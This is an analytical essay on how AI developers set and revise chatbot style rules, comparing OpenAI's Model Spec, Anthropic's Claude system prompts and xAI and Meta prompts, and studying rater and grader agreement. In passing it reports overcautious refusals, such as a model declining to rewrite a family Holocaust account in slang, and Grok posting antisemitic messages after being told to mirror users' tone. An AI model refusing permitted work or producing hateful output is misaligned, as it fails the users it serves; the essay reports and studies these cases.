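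Some of these reasons have weakened more than others. OpenAI acknowledged in March that the limits of earlier models mattered less and less. Missing context still matters, although ChatGPT's memory of past conversations supplies some of it for regular users. The need for predictability does not depend on how capable the model is. If anything, people who use a chatbot for work have more reason to want the same kind of answer from day to day when it does more of that work.

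The March post argued that a clear framework becomes more important as models become more capable, because ambiguity then does more harm. Seven months later OpenAI retired most of its style rules. The two can be reconciled, because the March argument was about value judgements on which people cannot all agree and which intelligence alone does not settle. In matters of style, each user can judge whether an answer suits them, and an attentive model can learn from their reaction, though only once they have reacted to something.

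### The update of 29 October 2026

The style rules had changed several times before. The version of 12 February already defined guidelines as instructions that context can override (OpenAI, 2025). Its announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, described one part on a warm, empathetic conversational style and another on formatting and delivery.

Later revisions appear in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a log of changes to ChatGPT's models. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI put the five levels into the order given above and expanded its examples of the model's default personality. The log lists two more revisions between the October 2025 version and the end of August 2026. The first, on 18 December 2025, added principles for users under 18. The second, on 18 August 2026, covered false premises and teenagers, and removed outdated guidance for models that could not reason before answering, probably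 including the old advice about showing calculations. Neither entry lists a new rule on tone or formatting.

The version of 29 October 2026 was a much larger change, reorganising the Spec around five values: being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and taking care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that OpenAI was retiring most of the detailed style guidance, "with style to adapt to what people prefer". OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the wider revision because models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover.

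Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI removed two whole user-level sections, "Love humanity" and "Be curious", along with other material on kindness. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity was never a matter of style, but finds the new Spec similar to the old one overall, in philosophy and in practice.

The revision kept the authority levels. User-level principles still need an explicit override, and guidelines still yield to context. The revision also moved a rule covering actions such as deleting files or spending money from root level to user level. Mowshowitz quotes the changelog entry: "Makes 'Control and communicate side effects' a user-level principle."

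Objectivity also stayed, as one of the stronger defaults. According to Newsroom America, users and developers can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but it should not infer that they want this from what it thinks they want to hear. The new approach to style does rely on that kind of inference, so a model may now conclude from past conversations that a user likes short paragraphs, but not that the user wants to hear one side of a political argument.

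To support this, OpenAI added a subsection called "consider context carefully", on how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to infer what a user wants. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adjust to a user's history without overgeneralising from it, overriding the details of the current request or revealing private information. For example, a user's frequent requests for tables at work don't imply that they want one in a letter of condolence.

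The new text warns that a model fails people where they most need it if it "optimizes for immediate approval", and substitutes its own judgement for theirs if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI was writing about instructions in general, but the same difficulty applies to style. A user who accepts ten bulleted answers without complaint may like bullets or may never have thought to object.

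### Where the house style went

"What people prefer" can mean what each person prefers or what most people prefer. Under the first reading, the two raters in the sleep example would each get the answer they like. Under the second, everyone gets the answer the majority likes, and training can turn a 60 to 40 preference into a nearly universal habit. The new guidance on memories suggests that OpenAI meant the first.

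But memory doesn't help when a new user types "Hello." The model still has to reply formally or casually, with or without an emoji. Whatever it usually does is its default, even if nobody has written it down. Retiring the rule removes only the public description of that default.

OpenAI had been adjusting style outside the Spec all year. According to its 2026 release notes, a new system prompt in January made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, then one of ChatGPT's everyday models, more conversational. In February the company made the model's tone more measured and made it more consistent about putting the most important information first. In March it cut down on caveats in the successor model, and then on teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe". In May it reported fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses from GPT-5.5 Instant.

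By January, users could also choose a base style for ChatGPT and adjust its warmth and use of emoji. In October 2026, three weeks before the new Spec, OpenAI began a worldwide release of GPT-6 with "Intelligent UI", which adds visuals and interactive elements to responses. Product design now partly determines whether an answer arrives as text at all. OpenAI had said in March that the Spec describes the model, not the whole product.

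Several of these changes brought the models closer to OpenAI's written rules. Putting the main point first and using fewer bullets, for example, both fit "Be clear and direct". The changes therefore do not show that OpenAI was ignoring its rules. Outsiders could make this comparison while the rules were public. The next update might make answers warmer or longer, and outsiders would have much less to compare it with.

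OpenAI has probably dropped most of its published house style and kept an unpublished one in its training, system prompts and settings. The new principle may also have made that style more flexible, and several kinds of evidence could show how much more flexible it is.

Researchers could start by sending ChatGPT a few hundred everyday requests from new accounts with default settings, and repeat this after each update. If nine in ten short answers were in prose regardless of who asked, ChatGPT would still have a house style on that point. Lists, emoji and words are easy to count, but people or another model would have to rate warmth.

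Next, researchers could keep the question the same and vary the context. Curiosity is a better trait to test than formatting, because before October 2026 models were supposed to stay curious until someone asked for something else, whereas formatting was already supposed to follow hints. They could put the encryption question to models from before and after the change, at the end of a long series of terse, technical questions and with no request about tone. If a newer model explained key exchange drily while an older one still exclaimed at its cleverness, the newer model would be following the new principle. One comparison would prove little, since new models differ in many ways, but a pattern across the traits that used to be user-level would be hard to explain otherwise.

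Behavioural tests can't show whether a team chose a style or training produced it by accident, so outsiders would need to see the annotation guidelines and system prompts. If OpenAI still instructed raters to mark down dry explanations, it would have moved the rule out of public view. If it instead instructed them to judge each answer by what that particular user had shown they wanted, it would have abandoned the rule. A change in tone that reached every account overnight, with no new model, would point to the system prompt. The training itself may also be changing. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI planned to explore how far models could learn directly from the Spec, and in October 2026 it reported trying new methods for teaching the five values.

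Outside testers can no longer check whether ChatGPT's style matches what OpenAI intends on the points covered by the retired rules. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own published documents, using each developer's models as judges, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. Its opening example is a failure of style, in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 breaks the rule on rational optimism. OpenAI has since published its own test suite, Model Spec Evals. Testers can still measure how optimistic ChatGPT sounds, but neither kind of test can find a breach of a rule that OpenAI has withdrawn.

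## Style rules in Claude's published prompts and in other developers' documents

Anthropic still publishes detailed style rules for its chatbot, Claude, as part of Claude's system prompts. The company can change these prompts quickly, but it keeps old versions online, so outsiders can see which rules it dropped or brought back.

### Which prompts are public

Every conversation on Claude's website and in its desktop and mobile apps starts with a system prompt. Anthropic posts a dated copy for each model. The archive goes back to July 2024, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026). The earliest prompts were single paragraphs or short blocks, according to *Evolution of Claude System Prompts*, while recent ones run to thousands of words. Anthropic also keeps revising the prompts of older models. Anthropic's *Prompt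 sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) has a version dated 9 November 2026, when Opus 5.5 was already available. (Anthropic translates the titles of these pages, in this case into Indonesian, but leaves the prompts in English.)

The archive has large gaps. According to Anthropic's index page, *System prompts*, updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. Those companies write their own system prompts or use none. Even for the apps, Anthropic publishes only one version of the prompt for each current model, and it uses that version in some chats with web search turned off.

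In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) adds that Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its tools for programming and office work. When he asked Claude Fable 5.1 about an instruction missing from the public text, its answer included descriptions of further prompt sections on memory, web search and creating files. A model's account of its own prompt can be wrong, but this one fits Anthropic's statement that other versions exist. A rule removed from the public prompt may therefore still reach Claude another way.

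### What allows an exception

Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) contains a prompt from November 2025 and a revision from January 2026. The January version has these style rules:

| Subject | Default | Stated exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Lists and bullet points | Prose in conversation, reports and explanations | The user asks, or the content needs a list to be clear |
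| Bold type and headings | As little as clarity allows | The user asks, or the content needs them to be clear |
| Emoji | None | The user asks, or used one in the last message |
| Cursing | None | The user asks, or curses a lot |
| Actions in asterisks, such as a written sigh | None | The user asks |
| Questions | No more than one per reply, after an attempt to answer | None |
| Warmth | Warm and kind, even when disagreeing | None |
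| Bullet points when declining a request | None | None |

A user can override the rules against emoji and cursing explicitly, by asking, or implicitly, by using emoji or cursing themselves. Anthropic defined the implicit override much more narrowly than OpenAI did in its example of the user who typed "yooooooooo". An emoji counts only if it appears in the message just before Claude's reply, so if a user sends a heart and then a message without emoji, the permission lapses. The threshold for cursing is higher because the user must curse "a lot", which presumably means more than one swear word. Even when an exception applies, Claude should use emoji judiciously and curse sparingly.

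OpenAI's examples left it unclear whether a reply to "Hello" should include a waving-hand emoji. The emoji rule settles that dispute by leaving the emoji out, and a rater can check this without guessing what the user would like.

The rule on lists is longer but resolves fewer disputes. In one paragraph, Anthropic told Claude that explanations should never contain bullets or numbered lists "anywhere". In another, it allowed lists when the content is multifaceted and a list is "essential" to express it clearly. A comparison of three phone contracts is an explanation with multifaceted content, so two careful raters could each cite a paragraph to support their choice. Neither paragraph mentions tables, which were the subject of that dispute. The sleep question is easier to settle because it is a simple question, for which the default is prose, so the rule goes against the rater who liked the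 bulleted answer.

Even where the table lists no exception, users may be able to change the default. According to the same prompt, they can record preferences about tone and formatting in their settings. Users can ask Claude to be less warm, but Anthropic did not tell the model to infer that preference from a message written in a cool tone.

### Refusals without bullet points

Anthropic gave reasons for only a few of these rules. Its reason for banning bullet points when Claude declines a request was that prose shows "additional care and attention", which "can help soften the blow". This is a claim about how people feel when a chatbot turns them down, and its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone likes bullet points in general. Researchers could test it by showing people the same refusal as a paragraph and as a list, then asking how considerate each one seemed.

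The claim is plausible for a user in distress, who might find a bulleted list of reasons cold. It is less plausible when the user mainly wants to know what to do instead, because alternatives are easier to pick out in a list.

Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) keeps the ban on bullet points in refusals and also includes a sample reply to a user who wants a drawing of the cover of *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*. Claude declines because the cover is under copyright, then offers two alternatives in a numbered list. The reply obeys the wording of the rule because numbers are not bullet points, but it is hard to see why a numbered list would soften a refusal when a bulleted one would not. Anthropic seems to have thought that a list would serve this reader.

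### How the rules changed

Much of the rule on lists is older than Opus 4.5. An earlier version of Anthropic's *System prompts* page already ruled out bullets in reports and explanations, in almost the same words. During 2026 Anthropic shortened and loosened the rule and dropped parts of it, though not for every model at once.

| Prompt | Lists in explanations | Emoji | Bullets when declining | Words to avoid |
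|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, January | Only on request or if essential | Restricted | Banned | No rule |
| Opus 4.8, 28 May | Only on request or if essential | Restricted, in fewer words | Banned | "genuinely", "honestly", "actually" |
| Fable 5, 9 June | Only on request or if essential | No rule | Banned | No rule |
| Opus 5, 24 July | On request or if helpful | No rule | No rule | "genuinely", "honestly", "straightforward" |
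| Fable 5.1, 1 September | On request or if helpful, but no formatting in personal chats | No rule | Banned | As for Opus 5 |
| Opus 5, 9 November | On request or if helpful | No rule | No rule | As in July, plus several turns of phrase |

The most consequential change to the rule on lists is a small change in wording. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026) allows lists only if they are "essential for clarity" or the user asks for them, while the prompts for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 allow lists that "help with clarity". Anthropic also cut the paragraph that banned lists from reports and explanations. Under the new wording, both raters in the sleep example can again defend their judgments, as they could under OpenAI's "judiciously".

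The prompt for Fable 5.1 also added a rule that Claude should use no formatting in friendly, personal or emotional chats, because formatting "lends a more formal and professional tone". This reason is another claim about readers. Under the rule, Claude would answer a user grieving for a pet in paragraphs but could still give a list to someone comparing phone contracts.

The emoji rule disappeared more abruptly. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) states the old rule in one sentence. Twelve days later the rule was missing from the Fable 5 prompt, and Anthropic did not restore it for Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. The newer models may use few emoji without an instruction, so the deletion does not show that Anthropic now welcomes them. Outsiders could check how often the newer models use emoji by counting them in responses.

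Other rules differed between models. Anthropic dropped the limit of one question per reply from the Fable 5.1 prompt but kept it for Opus 5. It kept the ban on bullets in refusals for Fable 5.1 after leaving it out for Opus 5. Both models were on sale at the same time, which suggests that the ban did not express a settled view of how to treat disappointed users.

The November text in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has a paragraph on style that was not there in July. It says Claude should write plainly, "the way a knowledgeable person would talk", and prefer short, direct sentences to "compressed or clever phrasing". Claude should also avoid asides between dashes, sentences that use a colon to set up a reveal, scare quotes around invented labels, and stock phrases such as "worth noting". Anthropic had added these rules by 30 October, along with advice against repeating users'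 messages back to them, which can seem rude.

### Tastes and corrections

Some of these rules seem intended to correct a model's past behavior. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025), Willison compared system prompts to warning signs, which suggest that somebody once did something foolish. He wrote that a system prompt can often be read as a list of things the model used to do before its developer told it to stop.

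If he is right, a rule should disappear when a new model no longer has the habit it corrects, and return if the habit returns. A rule that expresses the company's taste should stay the same from model to model.

The ban on "honestly" and similar words seems to be a correction for particular models rather than a matter of taste, because Anthropic has repeatedly removed and restored it. The ban was in the prompt for Opus 4.6, absent for Opus 4.7, back for Opus 4.8 with one word changed, absent for Fable 5, and back again for Opus 5. When Anthropic first dropped it, along with the rule on asterisks, Willison presumed that the new model no longer misbehaved in the same way. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, calls the rule a "hot fix" and suggests that the habit was hard to train out or was reported too late for training.

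The new paragraph for Opus 5 is stronger evidence, because Anthropic added it to the prompt of a model that was already in use. People probably noticed the mannerisms after release. Anthropic must object mainly to how often Claude used dashes, since the same prompt contains many of them, including in the kind of aside that Anthropic tells Claude to avoid.

Willison's reading fits the rules on cursing and warmth less well. Both rules are in all six prompts in the table, and it seems unlikely that every one of those models would otherwise have sworn at its users. The cursing rule also sets out when cursing is allowed, which a warning sign would not do. The warmth rule is better explained as a description of the manner Anthropic wants Claude to have.

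A rule against lists may well correct a habit left by training, like the one in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but calling that habit a fault is partly a matter of taste, because it began with raters who chose answers with lists. When Anthropic told Claude to write prose, it either judged that training had exaggerated what those raters wanted or decided that the raters were wrong.

It is harder to interpret why a rule was deleted than why it was added. The model may no longer have the habit the rule was meant to correct, the developer may have changed its mind, or there may be a technical reason. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic said that the newest models work better with less instruction and that examples tend to constrain them. He was talking about Claude Code, whose prompt is separate from the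 one for the apps, but the same thinking may explain why Opus 5 got one sentence about lists where Opus 4.5 had several paragraphs.

A correction can also cause a new problem. Breunig describes Fable 5 and Opus 5 as terrible writers that produce bulleted lists without the bullets, packing curt points into dense paragraphs. He blames this partly on a system prompt that discouraged bullets without explaining why. That could be true of Fable 5, which had the strict rule, but it doesn't explain Opus 5's writing, because Anthropic had already loosened the rule in that model's first prompt. If Opus 5 did write this way, its training was probably the cause, and the later instruction against compressed phrasing looks like an attempt to fix the problem.

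Researchers could separate corrections from tastes more directly by sending the same everyday requests to one model through the API, first with no system prompt and then with the published one. If "honestly" is common in the first set of answers and rare in the second, the rule corrects a habit. If neither set contains cursing, the cursing rule reflects a preference that training had already met. Anthropic has made this kind of comparison for safety and found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the Claude apps' prompt than through the API with no prompt.

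Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, a guide for people who build on the model, lists verbosity among the behaviours that most often need adjusting. Most of the app prompts from Opus 4.7 onwards also include an instruction to be brief.

### What Anthropic's constitution adds

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude is about character and judgement. Its reasons concern tone more than layout, so it offers little help in deciding between a list and a paragraph. It does explain why the company prefers giving reasons to laying down rules, using the example of a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. A model that learned to follow this rule even when it did not help the person might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about that person.

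A system prompt does not train the model, so a bad rule there should do less lasting harm. But the argument still supports the way Anthropic revised some of its style rules. The earlier bans on "honestly" gave no reason. For Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic added that Claude is honest by default and that such words "come off as disingenuous". A model given this reason can also apply it to "frankly", which is not on the list.

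The constitution also lets users change some of Claude's defaults, for example by asking for crude language or for harsh feedback without diplomatic softening. The prompts have the same exception for cursing but none for harshness. Under the prompts, Claude should be willing to disagree, but always "with kindness, empathy, and the person's best interests in mind". A novelist who asks for a brutal review of a first chapter would get one under the constitution, but would probably get a gentler one under a literal reading of the prompts. The two are consistent if kindness in the prompts is also a default that the novelist's request can override. Anthropic could state this explicitly, as it did for cursing.

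In another passage, Claude is meant to adapt its tone to the setting, as an actor would, while keeping the same values and personality. This gives a reason, missing from the prompts, for treating most style as adjustable, since a change of voice need not change Claude's character. OpenAI made a different distinction in 2025, when it made curiosity and optimism harder to change than formatting.

### Rules from xAI and Meta

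xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, began to publish Grok's system prompts in May 2025 on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The prompt for Grok 3 asked for the shortest possible answer that respected any preference the user had stated about length. A later prompt, for Grok 4, encouraged tables for comparisons and lists of items wherever they worked well.

In July 2025, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic messages. xAI blamed a set of instructions that included reflecting the tone of the post Grok was answering, and removed them. Copying a user's manner can be a way to respect their taste, but Claude's rule on emoji is safer because it lets the model copy only one small feature of a message.

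Meta published a suggested system prompt with its Llama 4 models in April 2025, for developers to use or change. The prompt instructs the model to notice when people only want to chat or vent, and otherwise to give insightful, in-depth answers. The model should never lecture, and should avoid phrases such as "it's important to" and "it's worth noting".

These documents and OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 give conflicting answers to several questions:

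| Question | One answer | A conflicting answer |
|---|---|---|
| How full should an explanation be? | Opus 5: a high-level summary unless the user asks for depth | Llama 4: in-depth, except when the user wants to chat or be heard |
| Should an explanation use lists or tables unasked? | Fable 5: no, unless they are essential | Grok 4: yes, wherever they work well |
| Does "talk like a realistic pirate" permit swearing? | OpenAI: yes, the request implies it | Opus 5: only if the user asks for swearing or swears a lot |
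| Can a user's manner alone make the model less warm? | OpenAI: yes | Opus 5: no such exception |

The conflict over length is weak evidence that these questions have no right answer. If the instructions are corrections, they depend on what each model does without them. Anthropic might ask a wordy model for summaries while Meta asks a terse one for depth, and both could be aiming for answers of the same length. The products also differ, since a reply on a social network has less room than an answer in a chat window, and a table that displays well in one application may be unreadable in another. Finding out whether the companies disagree about length would require comparing their models' answers to the same questions.

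The pirate example is a clearer comparison because OpenAI and Anthropic both describe when swearing is acceptable, so neither rule depends much on the model's habits. They draw the line in different places. OpenAI's rule suits users who expect a chatbot to infer from context that swearing is welcome, while Anthropic's suits users who would be unpleasantly surprised if it did. The choice is largely a matter of taste, although a survey could show whether more people are bothered by unwanted swearing or by its absence when they wanted it.

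The disagreement over warmth may also be one of taste. Anthropic could argue that people who write curtly are often tired or upset and need kindness most, while OpenAI could reply that a curt message is a fair sign that someone wants a brisk answer. Both arguments are partly claims about users, and each could be true of only some users.

The companies also agree on some rules. Meta in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 both told their models to avoid "worth noting". Because the two companies have different models, their agreement suggests that chatbot training commonly produces the phrase and that many readers tire of it. It is weaker evidence that the phrase is bad in itself, since a person who writes "it's worth noting" once in a letter annoys hardly anyone, while a chatbot can repeat it to millions of people every day.

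## How a written rule ends disagreement among raters

Without a written rule, a rater who compares two answers decides which is better, and in matters of style that often means which one they like. Once the annotation guidelines contain a rule, the rater's "A" or "B" records which answer follows it, although the reward model still receives only the letter.

In the sleep example, both raters at first report their taste honestly. Once the guidelines include the rule "use prose for short answers", the second rater still likes the list better but picks the prose. This vote is also honest, because the rater is now judging which answer follows the rule.

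### Describing opinions or applying a rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named these two ways of collecting labels in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, so the labels work like a survey. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply a single view set out in the guidelines and try to ignore their own. The researchers don't consider either better in general. Someone studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones. They criticize datasets whose creators never chose between the two, because those datasets neither show the range of opinion nor apply one opinion consistently.

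The choice also changes what a disagreement means. In a descriptive dataset, it may be a real difference of opinion, which the survey was meant to capture. In a prescriptive dataset, it means that either a rater has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate.

The researchers randomly divided 60 people in the UK into three groups of 20. Each group received different instructions for labelling the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. Three earlier raters had split two to one on every post. The table gives average agreement and Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

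| Question | Guidance | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The third group was given only a short definition and had to judge whether a post was abusive and targeted either a protected group or someone for belonging to one. Its members agreed no more than people giving personal opinions, so the detailed guidelines, rather than the new question, raised agreement. Without them, raters probably fell back on their own sense of what counts as abusive.

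The experiment was about hate speech, so its figures don't apply to house style. Some style rules, such as a ban on emoji, need far less explanation because anyone can see whether an answer contains one. But an instruction to use bullet points "judiciously" leaves about as much to the rater's judgment as the word "abusive" did.

Developers can also reduce disagreement by choosing like-minded raters. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues note in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) that OpenAI once selected raters partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers. In an early project, Anthropic largely let raters use their own intuitions about what "helpful" meant. Selecting like-minded raters has a similar effect to a written rule, but it leaves no text for outsiders to read and dispute. Röttger and colleagues count having such a visible text among the advantages of written guidelines.

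### What the votes no longer show

Suppose that 60% of a large pool of raters prefer the prose answer about sleep and 40% prefer the list. Two raters chosen at random agree if both pick prose or both pick the list, which happens 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. As before, the Bradley-Terry score gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41, in favour of prose.

The developer then adds the rule for prose, and 95% of raters follow it. The chance that two raters agree rises to 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, and the gap rises to ln(95/5), or about 2.94. The last column of the table shows what would have happened if the developer had chosen lists instead.

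| | No rule | Rule for prose | Rule for lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who like prose better | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Raters who choose prose | 60% | 95% | 5% |
| Chance that two raters agree | 52% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Score gap in favour of prose | 0.41 | 2.94 | −2.94 |

The raters who liked lists still like them, but under the rule for prose, at least 35 of every 40 of them now vote against their own taste. The developer cannot tell from the votes who they are, and a pool in which everyone loved prose could have produced the same data. Before the rule, the developer could at least see that the raters were divided.

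Raters also agree just as much when the rule goes against the majority. Their agreement is evidence that they understood and applied the rule, but it can't show that the developer chose the right one.

The rule for prose changes the data more than it changes the chatbot's behaviour. In the idealised training described earlier, with β = 0.1, a 60-to-40 vote for prose already made the chatbot write prose 98% of the time, and the rule removes most of the remaining 2%. The rule for lists would reverse the chatbot's habit, even though most raters prefer prose.

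Raters can reach high agreement without applying the rule. If prose is the right answer in every pair, raters who always choose prose without reading will agree perfectly. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports a similar problem with AI models acting as graders. The models gave most responses the same label, such as "safe", so their raw agreement was high but their agreement after correcting for chance was low. A developer testing a rule for prose should therefore include some pairs where an exception applies.

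The developer could keep the information that the rule removes by asking a sample of raters which answer follows the rule and which they would rather receive. Only responses to the first question would be used in training. Responses to the second would show that 40% of the raters still want lists, and whether that share changes.

### Reliable labels and valid labels

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what people use it to measure. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too high is reliable, but it gives the wrong weight. Labels collected under a style rule can be a reliable and valid record of which answers follow the rule, but they are not a valid record of what users want. A developer who reports that raters "preferred" prose under such a rule is misdescribing the labels.

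Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, found that AI graders can come to agree more without their grades getting closer to human opinion. They had five AI models from three companies grade answers against written criteria, then calculated which clauses the models disagreed on most. One of the models rewrote those clauses to be clearer, without seeing any human grades. Han and Kim then compared the new grades with existing human ones.

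On a set of news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the AI graders from 0.577 to 0.646, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rewriting the same number of other clauses resulted in 0.572, so choosing the disputed clauses mattered. But the graders' agreement with human experts did not detectably change (estimated difference −0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and general chat, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard the researchers set in advance.

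They explain that an unclear clause has several possible readings, and an editor without human ratings can't know which one the human raters had in mind. The rewritten clause may lead every grader to use the wrong reading. They recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using some human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. For a style rule, that would mean finding out what users or the developer wanted before making the wording more precise.

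The choice of examples also matters. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested whether language models can tell which requirements an automated checker can verify. More detailed instructions reduced the share of disputed cases by 30.9 percentage points for the EU's AI Act and by 19.6 points for rules from FINRA, an American financial regulator. The models were right on 57.7% of the cases that these instructions settled. With eight different but equally correct worked examples, the models settled a partly different set of cases and were right on 75.9% of them.

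The instructions helped somewhat, because a simple majority vote without them was right in only 49.3% of the cases that the first version settled. But the benefit depended heavily on which examples the researchers happened to choose. OpenAI relied on examples to show how much warmth or curiosity it wanted, and a different set under the same headings might have taught raters a noticeably different style. In a dispute of taste, raters would have no correct answer to compare that style against.

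### What a compliance score measures

In March 2026 OpenAI published a test of how well its models follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts covering 225 "focus areas", each an important clause of the Spec. Every prompt is a short conversation with a brief rubric that defines compliance for that case. An automated grader, OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking, receives the Spec, the conversation, the model's response and the rubric. It scores the response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the median is the final score. A 6 or 7 counts as compliant, and all lower scores count equally as noncompliant.

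| Model | Compliant responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

In almost every main section of the Spec, GPT-5 Thinking scored highest and GPT-4o lowest, with at least ten points between them. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the responses, so the scores could have been biased in its favour.

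The instructions for running OpenAI's *Model Spec Evals* include a sample result for the small model GPT-4o mini. It complied in 70.3% of style cases, compared with 62.2% of all cases and 39.3% of those in the section on doing the best work. The style figure is rough because that run used one response per prompt and one grade per response, while the results in the table used 20 responses per prompt and five grades per response. Still, the figure suggests that the style rules were easier for this model to follow than most. Sounding professional may be easier for a small model than solving a problem.

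In one of the test's examples, an application developer has instructed a chatbot to answer only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three romantic haiku to choose from. Under the rubric, a response with exactly one haiku is ideal and anything else fails, so a clumsy haiku would probably pass where three beautiful ones would fail. This is a sensible test of whether the model obeys the developer, but it doesn't show which chatbot writes better poems.

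A compliance score can also change when the answers don't. For example, the dry explanation of encryption violated the style rule "Be curious" in October 2025, but stopped being a violation when OpenAI removed that rule a year later. OpenAI tested older models against a Spec that had changed since it trained them, and Guo and Wolfe expect this to explain part of the improvement between generations.

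Sometimes a useful answer fails because of a rule's wording. Under one rule in the Spec, a model should respond to a dangerous situation with a disclaimer and generic advice. *SpecEval* found that graders marked several models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which could have saved a life. Another rule called for refusals of about one sentence. Graders applied it easily and failed many of Claude's refusals for being long and containing commentary. Some users might find a longer refusal more considerate, and it could comply with another company's house style.

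Answers of very different quality can also comply with the same rule. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025) describes a request for instructions on building weapons for self-defence in a dangerous area. Every OpenAI model declined to explain how to make a gun, and all the responses were compliant, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves.

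Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't weight cases by importance or frequency. They recommend comparing models within a section instead. Such a comparison can show which model is closer to the style OpenAI chose, but only users' own judgements can show whether they like that style.

### Words that still need interpreting

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* says that one reader of OpenAI's rules should be able to write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking them, though borderline cases may require judgement. The test suite suggests that the Spec didn't always meet this standard. Guo and Wolfe write that the Spec should in theory be enough for the grader, but that in practice adding a rubric to each prompt made the grades more accurate.

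Definitions clarify only some unclear words. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where a word has several meanings, from vagueness, where the meaning is clear but the boundary is not. "Bullet points" is ambiguous if it might or might not include numbered lists, and one sentence in the guidelines can settle that. "Short", in "use prose for short answers", is vague because everyone knows what it means, but raters may still disagree about whether a 120-word answer is short. "Judiciously" is harder because raters have to decide both what would help a reader and how much help is enough.

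Zhang, Sleight and colleagues measured how much graders still disagree when they apply the same document. They asked three AI models to judge 5,000 responses against the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48.1% of the responses as violations or unclear cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%, and OpenAI's o3 35.5%. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5% of responses, compared with the roughly 51% expected if each had flagged its share at random. Claude and Gemini agreed on 72.4%, and o3 and Gemini on 76.8%. Fleiss' kappa for all three models was 0.42, far below the 0.78 for the people who used detailed hate speech guidelines.

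The comparison is loose because the researchers designed the requests to bring values into conflict. Everyday questions would probably cause less disagreement. When they examined the disputed cases, they found that most of the disagreements came from different readings of the Spec rather than from oversights.

In one case, a user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen Z slang and emoji, and the model declined. Gemini judged this compliant because the Spec allows a model to push back politely when a request seems to go against the user's interests. Claude judged it a violation because the Spec allows users to have their own material transformed. Both graders could cite a passage, and reading the Spec more carefully would not have settled which passage mattered more.

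Human raters face the same problem. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes law examination answers that the Thai marking regulations did not fully cover. In the case it examines most closely, three human examiners and three AI graders all noticed which citation the candidate had left out, but disagreed about how many marks to deduct. One examiner was strict in all three disputed cases, the other two were lenient in all three, and the AI graders were in between each time. A larger group of 29 raters was divided in the same way. More training in the existing rules would not have helped, because each side already interpreted them consistently.

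*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale, using 13 AI models and 14 earlier studies. In the seven studies where human raters were more consistent, the models agreed with a human rater about 89% of the time on clear texts but 66% on texts that divided people. The paper attributes much of this disagreement to unclear texts or instructions. If that is right, replacing human raters with AI graders won't remove disagreement over a word like "judiciously".

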